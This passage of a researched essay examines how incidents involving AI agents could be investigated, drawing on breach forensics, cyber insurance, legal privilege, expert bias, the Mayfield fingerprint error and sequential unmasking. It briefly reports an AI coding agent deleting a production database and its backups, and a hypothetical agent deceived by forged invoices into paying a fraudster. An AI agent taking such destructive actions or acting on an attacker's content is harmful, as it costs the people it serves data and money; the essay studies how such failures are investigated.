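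Public databases can make such accounts look more settled than they are. The AI Incident Database entry on PocketOS collects press reports based on Crane's post. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated three days after the deletion, attributes it to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". The entry also lists significant data loss, although Railway reports that it recovered everything. For PocketOS, a researcher counting causes across these databases would be relying on one founder's account of his own suppliers.

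## Investigators hired by insurers and lawyers

The PocketOS and Amazon accounts came mostly from people with a stake in the dispute. After a data breach at an American company, the company's insurer often pays for an outside forensic firm to investigate. Breach investigation is the existing market closest to one for investigating AI agents. These firms will probably investigate some agent incidents too, since a cyber policy may cover the loss when an agent leaks customers' data.

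Three studies describe how the market works. *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) draws on interviews with 29 people, mostly insurers, lawyers and technical investigators, and on the lists of approved firms that 24 insurers had published. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) and *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) both draw on those interviews and 40 more. Because the three papers rest on one body of evidence, they can't confirm one another. Interviews are useful for learning what lawyers do and why, but they are a poor measure of how often lawyers do it.

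### From the hotline to the forensic firm

In the United States, an insured breach usually goes like this:

1. The company notices signs of a break-in and calls its insurer's hotline. The person who answers often works for a law firm.
2. The lawyer recommends a forensic firm from the insurer's panel, a list of firms whose bills the insurer has agreed to pay.
3. The lawyer often hires that firm on the company's behalf, decides what it will examine and supervises it from day to day.
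4. The forensic firm reports to the lawyer, who tells the insurer how things are going, mostly by phone.

More than 4,000 incidents went through law firms in 2018, according to Schwarcz and colleagues. The arrangement helps a small company that has never hired an investigator get one quickly, at a price the insurer has already negotiated (typically about 30% below the market rate in Woods and Böhme's sample), without having to bargain while a hacker is still in its systems.

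But the forensic firm depends on a few law firms for its next job. Woods and colleagues found that four law firms held 38% of the law-firm places on insurers' panels, and that 80% of the insurers listed the most popular firm. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that the breach coach, the lawyer who runs the response, "is the most important client", ahead of the company with the breach.

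### Privilege and the Capital One ruling

Lawyers run these investigations largely because they can offer confidentiality. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery, but two rules limit this. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with consultants the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so the people suing can usually get the server logs, but they may not get the expert's analysis of them.

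A court denied this protection to a report on a 2019 breach at Capital One, in which a hacker stole the personal data of about 100 million customers. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and both signed an agreement with the forensic firm Mandiant to have it investigate at the lawyers' direction. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In June 2020 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Capital One*, upheld an earlier order that the bank hand it over.

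The dispute was about work-product protection. No one contested that a lawsuit had been a real likelihood when Mandiant did the work, but Capital One also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report if no lawsuit had been in prospect. The bank argued that Mandiant would then have concentrated on repairs, but the court was unconvinced. Mandiant had been under contract to the bank since 2015, and its work order from January 2019 covered the same services as the agreement signed after the breach. The bank had paid Mandiant first from a retainer it classed as a "business critical" expense and then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later relabelled those payments as legal costs. The report had also gone to the board, financial regulators, the outside auditor and dozens of employees.

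The ruling did not abolish privilege for breach investigations, and other courts have protected similar reports. But much of what counted against Capital One was sensible. It had arranged for an investigator before it needed one and had shown the findings to people who could act on them. Lawyers who wanted to avoid the same result had a reason to hire a firm that did not know the company's network and to let fewer people read its conclusions, and Schwarcz and colleagues found lawyers doing both.

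### Reports that nobody writes

Lawyers can most reliably keep a report out of court by not having one written. None of the 23 breach lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged a written final report, and about half normally told the forensic firm not to produce one. One lawyer recalled getting written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

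Lawyers were less willing to request a report when the company's defences had been poor or a lawsuit was likely. Anyone who studied only the reports that were written would therefore underestimate how often breaches result from basic neglect.

Lawyers also kept recommendations out of writing. One explained that if the investigators propose nine improvements and the company makes three, a later victim can cite the other six as proof of negligence. Many lawyers thought oral advice was enough. Investigators replied that staff leave, that nobody can read out a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block, and that a technical department finds it harder to get money for repairs without a written recommendation.

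When investigators wrote a report, lawyers helped shape it. A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. OpenAI also commented on drafts by METR and Redwood Research, but those researchers told their readers. A breached company's technical staff may get only a lawyer's summary of the forensic firm's findings.

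The studies did not measure whether companies without a report suffered more breaches later. The evidence of harm is practitioners' opinion, and practitioners have an interest in the matter because forensic firms sell reports and follow-up work, and lawyers sell confidentiality. Still, several lawyers conceded that oral advice was not enough, which went against their profession's usual practice.

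Insurers, who pay for much of this work, rarely see the results in writing. Woods and colleagues found that one of the largest American cyber insurers received a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. A broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them take a photograph. The lawyers feared that sharing a document would waive privilege, and some worried that the insurer would use it to refuse the claim or raise the premium. Most insurers accepted this because their policies also cover lawsuits over the breach, so a damaging report could cost them money too. Insurers can get a report if they insist. Schwarcz and colleagues heard of a foreign insurer that refused to pay until it saw one, and the policyholder gave in.

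Breaches of payment-card data show that a company can give outsiders a written report and still keep its lawyers' investigation privileged. The card industry's rules require a certified investigator, whose report goes to the industry's standards council. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target had one investigation done for the card companies and another for its lawyers. Target accepted that the plaintiffs could have the first report, and the court protected the second.

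Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar exchange for all breaches. A new privilege would cover the response to a breach no matter who ran it, and companies could share findings with insurers or regulators without losing the privilege. In return, they would have to preserve and disclose specified evidence. This would probably lead to more candid reports, but people harmed by a breach would have to pay for their own analysis of the raw evidence.

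That drawback would be greater with an AI agent. Privilege probably would not protect the transcript because, like a server log, it exists whether or not anybody calls a lawyer. But much of the best evidence about why an agent acted comes from rerunning it afterwards, as Anthropic's September investigation showed. If a lawyer commissions the reruns, the company may be able to keep them confidential. Someone suing the company could then read what the agent did but could not repeat the reruns without access to the same version of the model.

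### Experts drift towards the side that hires them

A forensic firm that wants more work from a lawyer has a conflict of interest. An expert's opinion can also drift towards the side that hired them, even if they aren't trying to please it. This drift, called adversarial allegiance, is hard to detect in real cases because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, removed that difficulty with an experiment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files on four sex offenders, and randomly led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard measures of risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. Since the files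 were identical and the sides were random, the supposed employer is the likely reason.

The two groups' average scores differed by 0.85 standard deviations in the most affected comparison and by less in the others. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.85 means that an average prosecution expert would score the offender higher than about 80% of defence experts would. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much greater on the more subjective measure, the PCL-R, which asks for judgements about traits such as lack of remorse. The other measure, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts in the record, such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

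This finding doesn't show how far an analyst of AI agents would lean toward the side that hired them. Reading software logs may leave less room for bias than judging remorse does. But a panel firm may have more reason to please its clients than the psychologists did, because it depends on the same few lawyers year after year, while they were hired for one job.

The comparison between the two measures suggests that, in the invoice case, experts for the wholesaler and the vendor will agree on whether human approval was switched on, because the settings history records it. They have much more room to disagree about whether the model should have detected the new account number, or about which factor was the main cause, and an insurance payment may depend on the main cause.

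### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Many liability policies were written before companies used AI agents and don't mention them. An insurer may therefore have to pay for an agent's mistake under a policy it priced without considering agents. Some insurers have responded with exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover harms such as injury, property damage and defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for several other kinds of liability policy. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

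Other companies sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025, Armilla began offering a policy through the Lloyd's insurance market for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with certification against AIUC-1, a standard it helped to create. These products show that a market exists, but not that the policies pay reliably or that certified agents cause fewer losses.

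Under a policy that covers poor performance, the investigator has to compare the agent's error rate with the rate agreed beforehand. Reruns can help measure the error rate, but a single disastrous payment by the agent may fall within the agreed rate. An insurer that also certifies the agent should test it carefully, because poor testing puts the insurer's own money at risk. After an incident, however, the insurer has the same conflict of interest as an evaluator, because a fault in the agent may also reveal a fault in the certificate.

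### One claim and three findings

Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays ten forged invoices of $40,000 each before anyone notices. No human approved the payments, because the wholesaler had switched off human approval for payments under $50,000. The wholesaler loses $400,000 and cannot recover any of it from the fraudster.

The wholesaler has insurance against payment fraud that pays up to $250,000 after a $25,000 deductible. The policy excludes losses caused by a fault in an AI system and requires the wholesaler to keep human approval switched on. The vendor has promised to compensate customers for faults in the agent, including its model, and the vendor's insurer covers that promise after the first $50,000. These terms are invented, and real policies vary a great deal.

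| Main cause, according to the investigator | Wholesaler bears | Wholesaler's insurer pays | Vendor bears | Vendor's insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: the fraudster deceived the agent | $150,000 | $250,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Model fault: the agent failed to check the account | $0 | $0 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| User error: the wholesaler switched off approval | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The same facts could support a finding of model fault, attack or user error. The wholesaler's insurer, which might choose the investigator, saves $250,000 if the finding is model fault or user error. The vendor's insurer saves $350,000 if the finding is an attack or user error. Neither insurer pays if the finding is user error, and the wholesaler bears the whole loss.

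Either insurer could get a finding of user error by asking the investigator only whether approval was switched on. The investigator might then never check whether the agent would still have paid with a person nominally approving each invoice, or whether the vendor had recommended leaving approval off.

The wholesaler's insurer could instead pay the wholesaler its $250,000 sooner and argue about the cause later. Insurers usually have a right, called subrogation, to take over a customer's claim against whoever caused the loss. But the insurer would then want a finding of model fault, so that it could recover the money from the vendor.

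If the fraud policy instead excluded every loss involving AI, the wholesaler's insurer would pay nothing under any of the three findings. It would need to know only that an agent had made the payments, and would have no financial reason to find out why.

### When an insurer wants to know the cause

Insurers have better reasons than most to look for causes. An insurer that learns which settings lead to losses can charge more to cover them or refuse to cover them. It also sees many claims, while a single deployer may see one serious incident in years. It can demand records before it pays, and it doesn't sell the model it is examining.

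The breach market offers some reassurance that insurers won't use investigators to avoid paying. Woods and Böhme note that panel firms act in the policyholder's interest, so insurers don't use the information these firms collect to deny cover. They also cite an analysis of more than a hundred cyber policies that found no evidence of exclusions for employees' errors. The main distortion in that market came from the fear of lawsuits. AI exclusions that depend on the cause of an incident could add a second distortion by giving insurers a reason to use investigations to deny claims.

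Insurers may want to learn from incidents, but a written record can also cost them money. An insurer that covers lawsuits as well as repairs may save more by keeping one damaging report out of court than it would gain from the lesson, especially if competitors could use the lesson too. Several people told Schwarcz and colleagues that insurers also hesitated to demand reports for fear of losing customers. Some insurers would not have known what to do with a report.

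An insurer can also respond to losses without understanding them, by raising prices or withdrawing cover. One underwriter described overhauling a company's approach to ransomware, after heavy losses in 2020, "from my understanding and not from real data". *Economics of incident response panels in cyber insurance*, by Arce, Woods and Böhme, reports that research has found cyber insurance ineffective at improving customers' security before a breach. That is a poor record for an industry with a financial interest in prevention. US transport investigators bar insurers' representatives from their inquiries.

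Insurers could still improve the evidence by changing what their policies require. By 2022 one insurer had drafted a clause requiring customers to hand over every report by an outside firm, but it had not yet pushed customers to accept the clause. For AI agents, such a clause would also need to cover transcripts, settings histories and access to the same version of the model, and take effect as soon as the customer reports an incident. Otherwise, a developer that deletes its records after 30 days could destroy the evidence before the insurer and the lawyers agree on who should examine it.

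## The Brandon Mayfield fingerprint error and the experiments that followed

In 2004, three FBI fingerprint examiners and a court-appointed expert all matched a print from a terrorist attack to the wrong man. Unlike the insurers and vendors in the invoice case, none of them had a financial stake in the answer. Psychologists have since tested how far irrelevant information sways experts, including digital forensic examiners and workplace accident investigators.

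### How the FBI identified the wrong man

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of fingerprints from the bag abroad through Interpol. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General describes what happened next in its *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, part of its 2006 report on the error.

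At the FBI Laboratory, an examiner named Terry Green marked seven features of one print so that a computer could search for similar ones. The FBI's databases held the prints of more than 47 million people. The search of its criminal file returned 20 candidates, and Green decided that the fourth was the source. As was normal practice, he did not compare the remaining candidates.

The fourth candidate was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, whose prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager. FBI rules required a second examiner to verify the match. Green's unit chief, Michael Wieners, gave the job to John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience. Massey knew that Green had declared a match, and on March 19 he confirmed it. Wieners then agreed with both men without doing a full examination himself.

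The upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's finger. Green attributed the mismatch to a separate touch, perhaps by someone else. Wieners accepted this, although he later said the area had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Two other FBI examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither had time to study them properly. One thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

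FBI agents followed Mayfield around the clock. They learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but found nothing that specifically tied him to Madrid. On April 13 the FBI heard that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later, without asking for the Spanish laboratory's reasons, the FBI Laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" in the match. The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6.

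A judge allowed Mayfield's lawyers to choose a fingerprint expert, and they chose Kenneth Moses, one of three people the FBI Laboratory had recommended. On May 19, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

The Spanish police had found documents with Daoud's name in an apartment where suspects had blown themselves up, and already had his prints from an immigration offence. His middle finger matched the print, including the upper left part, and his thumb matched another print on the same bag. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on May 24.

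| Who examined the print | What they already knew | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The computer had ranked Mayfield's print fourth of 20 | Match |
| Massey | Green had declared a match | Match |
| Wieners | Green and Massey had declared a match | Match |
| Moses | The FBI had declared a match | Match |
| Three Spanish teams | The FBI had declared a match, and their own laboratory had disagreed | No match |

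The Spanish teams also knew the FBI's conclusion and had heard Wieners defend it in Madrid. They found seven similarities with Mayfield's print but rejected the theory of a separate touch, because the finger had pressed equally hard in both parts. So knowing an earlier result does not force an examiner to agree with it. The Spanish teams may have found it easier to disagree because they worked for a different organisation, whose first answer had been negative.

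### Two inquiries into the error

The FBI first blamed the error on an image of "substandard quality". A laboratory official told congressional committees that its examiners had since seen a better image in Madrid. Nobody at the laboratory had seen a better image of the print from the bag; the examiners had brought back better copies of Daoud's prints. The Inspector General attributed the false statement to a misunderstanding and found that image quality had not caused the error. Like Anthropic in July 2026, the FBI gave its explanation quickly and mainly blamed the conditions of the work rather than the judgement of whoever did it.

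In June 2004 the FBI brought in seven outside fingerprint experts, five of whom it had recruited itself. They had two days, could interview three staff members and could not take the images away. The FBI also presented many facts to them as settled before anyone had investigated those facts. The Inspector General's office later interviewed about 70 people, consulted three fingerprint examiners of its own and compared the features the FBI had used to identify each man. It disagreed with the seven experts on several points and attributed this mainly to having more time and information. Similarly, METR and Redwood's findings at OpenAI changed when they received more transcripts.

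Even this investigation had limits. The Inspector General wanted to examine the conduct of the department's lawyers too, but the Deputy Attorney General gave that part to another office. Massey declined to be interviewed.

### Reasoning backwards from the suspect's print

The Justice Department's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* starts with an unlucky resemblance between Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints. Ten features of the print from the bag were broadly consistent with both. This was partly a result of searching a huge database, because a program that looks for the closest prints will find innocent people whose prints are unusually close. One outside expert had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one involved a computer search. Investigators who search millions of agent transcripts for signs of misconduct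 face a similar danger, since the most suspicious-looking run may still involve no misconduct.

The resemblance led the FBI's examiners to a second error, which the Inspector General called circular reasoning. An examiner should decide what the blurred print from a crime scene shows before comparing it with the suspect's clear print. Once Green had seen how much Mayfield's print resembled the blurred print from the bag, he began to use Mayfield's print as a guide to what the blurred one showed.

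The computer search had recorded the seven features Green marked before he knew of Mayfield. He later changed the type or position of five of them, and each change made the feature fit Mayfield's print better. The Inspector General compared the original markings with Daoud's print and found that four of those five had been correct. Green eventually listed 15 features in common with Mayfield, but five of them did not exist on the finger that had made the print.

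The other causes were similar. Green and Wieners relied on tiny details such as pores where these agreed with Mayfield's print, and treated those that disagreed as distortion. Their explanation for each larger difference was plausible by itself, but together the explanations required too many coincidences. In April the laboratory missed its chance to correct the mistake, and the Inspector General attributed this mostly to the laboratory's overconfidence in its own examiners.

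An investigator of an AI agent can reason backwards in the same way. If she first reads the end of a transcript, where the agent deletes a database, an ambiguous early remark such as "clean this up" may look like the first sign of a plan. Writing down her interpretation of the early steps before reading the end would at least let her see whether it changed.

### What the examiners knew about Mayfield

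Mayfield's religion played no part in the original match. The examiners' records gave his name, arrest and military service, and the Inspector General found no evidence that the laboratory knew he was a Muslim until after Massey had verified the result. Hiding case information from Green would therefore not have prevented the error, because Mayfield's print misled him, and he had to look at it eventually.

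By the time the Spanish police objected, the examiners knew about Mayfield's religion and his client. One admitted that the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically if it had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that this knowledge probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, though less than the resemblance between the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence did.

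The two inquiries disagreed about whether knowing Green's conclusion had biased the verification. Several members of the FBI's outside panel thought it had "tainted" the later examinations, and Wieners admitted that it had biased his. The Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that it had biased Massey, who had left no notes, and gave weight to the fact that Moses had reached the same answer without pressure to agree with a colleague.

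That is good evidence that workplace pressure was not the only explanation, but the earlier result could still have influenced Moses, because he knew about it too. He later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". A stronger test would have been to give the two prints to an examiner who had never heard of the case.

The FBI's wider record also gave reason to doubt verification by a second examiner. Its examiners said that a second examiner almost never declined to verify a match, and Wieners had not settled a single such disagreement since 2001, in thousands of identifications. *Circular Reasoning and Task-Irrelevant Information In The Mayfield Case* (Halkides, 2023) quotes a 2005 review by Simon Cole in which more than one examiner had supported 12 of 22 known misattributions. These cases show that a second examiner can miss an error,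 but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because errors that the second examiner catches rarely become known cases.

### Five experts and their own old cases

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron used the Mayfield case to mislead fingerprint experts. They recruited five experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at some point in the following year without knowing when. For each expert, the researchers retrieved a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

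A colleague then showed each expert his or her own old pair and said these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts could take as long as they liked and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One expert again called the prints a match. Three now said they definitely did not match, and one said there was not enough information to decide.

Five people are too few to estimate how common such reversals are. The experiment also had no comparison group of examiners who saw their old prints again without the story, and examiners sometimes change their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners did so about 10% of the time. If that rate applied here, the chance of at least four reversals among five experts would be roughly 1 in 2,000, so ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation.

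The story was also far stronger than most of what an examiner hears at work, because it effectively told the experts the answer. It pushed them away from a match, whereas the Mayfield error was a false match. An examiner may need less persuasion to withhold an identification than to make one that could send somebody to prison, so the experiment does not show how easily context produces false matches, the more dangerous mistake.

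Weaker context appears to have weaker effects. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early follow-up in which fingerprint examiners heard that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They changed 17% of their own earlier judgements, a modest increase over the usual 10% or so, though the two figures come from different studies. The size of the effect in ordinary casework remains uncertain.

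The existence of confirmation bias is better established. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, in which confirmation bias influenced the results. The paper also calls this research "still in its infancy" and notes that ambiguous evidence leaves more room for bias. In agent transcripts, the time of a command is rarely ambiguous, but the agent's reason for sending it often is.

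### The same hard drive under different briefings

Searching a suspect's computer is much closer to reading an agent's logs. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), a review by the US government's standards institute, NIST, judged the underlying methods reliable when used appropriately. Copying a hard drive, for example, does not add information to it. But an examiner still has to decide where to look and what a file means.

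Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, tested that part of the work. They gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same evidence file, which contained 11 relevant traces, and varied what they told them about the case. Nobody found all 11, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*. Examiners who had heard that the suspect might be innocent found the fewest, and those who had heard of a possible motive found the most, Berney-Edwards reports in *Are Digital Forensics Experts prone to bias?*

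All 11 traces were in the file, so the examiners who knew of a motive did better work on this measure. They may have learned from the briefing where to look, or had more reason to keep looking. An investigator who knows nothing about an incident may therefore miss evidence that a better-informed one would find. The harm came from the suggestion of innocence, which seems to have made examiners search less thoroughly. An analyst who hears that a test was misconfigured might likewise stop looking once she finds the misconfiguration.

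The examiners also differed a lot in what they noticed, how they interpreted it and what they concluded. For agent investigations, this may be a bigger problem than the briefing. If trained people overlook traces in a file prepared for an experiment, one analyst's failure to find deception in a transcript of several million tokens is weak evidence that there was none.

The study has limits. It divided 53 people among several briefings, so each group was small, and most participants came from Norway. No real suspect's freedom depended on their answers. In a real case, they might have searched longer or been under more pressure to finish quickly.

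### Investigators who blame people

Workplace safety investigators, like investigators of AI agent incidents, have to choose among several causes that may all be real. In *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, MacLean and Dror (2023) measured how much more readily these investigators attribute an accident to a person than to the situation. When they combined the results of several studies, they found that professional investigators were more inclined to blame people than students were. The professionals were also wrongly confident that they were being objective.

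Training and experience might reduce this bias, but experience may also cause it. Someone who has investigated many accidents in which workers broke the rules will expect to find a broken rule in the next one. That expectation may be a reasonable starting point, but it becomes a bias if it replaces evidence about the accident. The bias can also suit the employer, much as blaming the operators protected the technology in Elish's cases.

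MacLean's earlier experiments used a mock industrial accident. Telling participants beforehand about the safety record of the worker or the equipment biased the findings of both undergraduates and professional investigators. Teaching them about tunnel vision reduced the effect. In the invoice case, the vendor's engineer gave the outside expert the same kind of information when he told her that the model "does this sometimes".

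It is less clear which way this preference would push an investigator of an AI agent. In the experiments by Awad and colleagues and by Carro and Lagnado, lay participants sometimes held the human more responsible and sometimes the AI. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with professional investigators and agent transcripts.

Professionals are also prone to outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey had demonstrated with students. *Investigators are human too*, a study of how people judge patient safety incidents, found that expertise made participants less inclined to recommend punishment. But the proportion of experts and healthcare staff who recommended punishment doubled when the patient died.

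### The reform reports of 2009 and 2016

*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 report by a National Academy of Sciences committee, concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or source with a high degree of certainty. It recommended that Congress create an independent national institute for forensic science and fund the removal of public laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors. It also called for research on error rates and on how context biases examiners.

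The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology argued in its 2016 report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, that experience cannot establish the accuracy of a method that depends on human judgement. Researchers have to give many examiners samples whose source the researchers know and count the mistakes. The council found that such studies had validated fingerprint analysis, but with more errors than jurors were likely to expect. It estimated from one study that false matches could occur as often as once in 306 comparisons, and from another, as often as once in 18. Both figures are cautious upper limits, and many of the errors in the second study may have been clerical.

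The National District Attorneys Association and the FBI both accused the council of ignoring existing research. The association also accused it of intruding on the role of judges, who decide what evidence a jury may hear. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt the council's recommendations on admissibility. In January 2021 the department published a longer rebuttal, disputing that studies of this design were the only way to establish a method's validity.

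Some objections to the numbers have merit. Volunteers who know they are in a study may behave differently from examiners at work, and a laboratory's second examiner should catch some of the first one's mistakes. An average from many laboratories is also a poor guide to how one examiner will do on one difficult print. These objections are reasons to test laboratories under realistic conditions, but they do not justify telling a jury that the method never fails, as many fingerprint examiners had done before the Mayfield case.

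The recommendation on independence had the least success. Congress never created the national institute, and most public laboratories in the United States, including the FBI Laboratory, still belong to law enforcement agencies. Houston is an exception, having moved its laboratory out of the police department in 2014. A national commission began advising the Justice Department on forensic science in 2014, but the department let it expire in 2017.

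Technique and testimony have changed more. After the Mayfield case, the Inspector General made 18 recommendations to the FBI Laboratory. Five years later, the laboratory had its examiners document the crime-scene print separately from the comparison, and used blind verification in certain cases, according to Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*. PBS's *Can unconscious bias undermine fingerprint analysis* reports that the FBI has stopped testifying that fingerprints are infallible. A 2023 amendment to the federal rules of evidence clarified that an expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of the method, and the accompanying notes warned forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty.

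The FBI could change its techniques without giving up control of its laboratory, which may be why those changes came more easily. An AI company could likewise adopt such techniques and keep control of its own investigations.

### Seeing bias in other people

Before the experiment with the five experts, co-author David Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain that examiners would not change their decisions. He told Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

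A larger survey suggests that his confidence was common. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (2017), Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues questioned 403 forensic examiners from 21 countries. About 71% agreed that cognitive bias was a concern in forensic science as a whole, and 52% agreed that it was a concern in their own discipline, but only 26% thought it influenced their own judgements. Psychologists use the term "bias blind spot" for this tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself.

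The percentages do not prove that any particular examiner was wrong. Bias could be a serious concern for the whole field even if it affected only a quarter of examiners, so some of those who denied being biased may have been right. But examiners have little way of knowing, because a biased interpretation feels like an ordinary one to the person making it. Green had Daoud's prints in front of him during the overnight re-examination of May 2004, yet he told the Inspector General that nothing in it had convinced him he had made a mistake.

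So even if an investigator sincerely says that she ignored the vendor's briefing, or that the developer's payment did not affect her, this is weak evidence that her finding is sound. Her notes from before and after the briefing would be more useful, as Green's seven original marks were to the Inspector General.

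## Sequential unmasking and blind verification in forensic laboratories

Because examiners are poor judges of their own bias, some forensic scientists have tried to control what examiners know and when they learn it. In sequential unmasking, an examiner receives information in a fixed order and records a judgement before each release. In blind verification, a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first result. The Houston Forensic Science Center, an independent laboratory, uses blind verification in some cases. It also slips fake cases into its staff's ordinary work, and is one of the few laboratories to have published the results.

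### One DNA case, step by step

*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed the procedure for DNA evidence. Even DNA analysis depends heavily on the analyst's judgement when samples are old, damaged or mixed.

A DNA profile lists the variants, called alleles, that a person has at certain places in the genome. People usually have two at each place, one from each parent, and laboratories label them with numbers. In an invented example, police investigating a stabbing find DNA on the handle of the victim's kitchen knife and arrest a man who confesses. At one place in the genome, the handle sample shows clear signals for alleles 12, 14 and 15, and a faint signal for 17 that could be real or could be noise.

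An analyst who already knew the suspect's profile could make the faint signal fit. If he had alleles 15 and 17, she would be inclined to call it real. If he had two copies of 15, she would be inclined to call it noise. Under the 2008 procedure, the work goes like this:

1. A case manager, who is a qualified colleague, reads the file and decides what to test and how. He tells the analyst that the sample came from a knife handle, because this may affect how she extracts the DNA. He holds back the confession and both people's profiles.
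2. The analyst interprets the sample by itself. She records the alleles, estimates how many people contributed, and judges how likely it is that the test missed an allele. She also writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor. In this case she decides that there were two people and that the 17 is probably real.
3. The case manager releases the victim's profile, since her DNA should be on her own knife. She has 12 and 14. The analyst records that the other person probably has 15 and 17.
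4. The analyst calculates how common people with those alleles are in the relevant populations.
5. Only now does the case manager release the suspect's profile, and the analyst compares it with what she has written.

Suppose the suspect has two copies of 15. The analyst may then decide that the 17 was noise, but she has to record the change so that a defence lawyer can see she made it after looking at the suspect's profile. She doesn't need to know about the confession at any stage.

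In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015) thought this rule too weak, because recording a biased change makes the bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, keeps the order, but the analyst also records how confident she is in each judgement before she sees the suspect's profile, and the laboratory limits what she can change afterwards.

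They suggest several limits without choosing one. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let analysts add to their first interpretation but not delete from it. It could also make the limit depend on the analyst's confidence. If she had marked the 17 as doubtful, she could revise it and explain why. If she had marked it as certain, the laboratory might have a second examiner review the change blind, or forbid the change. A sample with many doubtful features could go to several examiners, who would interpret it separately before any of them saw a suspect's profile.

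A strict limit on revising the original markings can stop an analyst from correcting a real oversight that the comparison reveals. The case for some limit rests partly on known errors. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study in which an examiner who made a false match had substantially revised the original markings after seeing the reference print. Green had done the same in the Mayfield case. These two false matches suggest that a supervisor should review such revisions, though they can't show how often the revisions are harmful.

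### Ranking information by its power to mislead

Sequential unmasking deals with bias from a suspect's sample, and the case manager deals with bias from the police file. Dror and colleagues list three other sources of bias that these measures do little to address. The content of the evidence may sway an examiner, as when a handwriting examiner has to study a threatening letter. Examiners also bring expectations from earlier cases, and their organisation's culture may favour certain answers.

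The procedure also assumes there is a reference sample to hold back, and a pathologist examining a body usually has none. In 2021 Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, which can order any kind of information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes its three criteria, which are how strongly an item could sway the expert (biasing power), how little it depends on somebody's interpretation (objectivity), and how much it matters to the question (relevance). Experts start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, so a pathologist would examine the body before reading a witness's account of the death. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) extends the idea to detectives, who should watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements. An analyst of an AI agent could likewise read its commands before its explanation of them.

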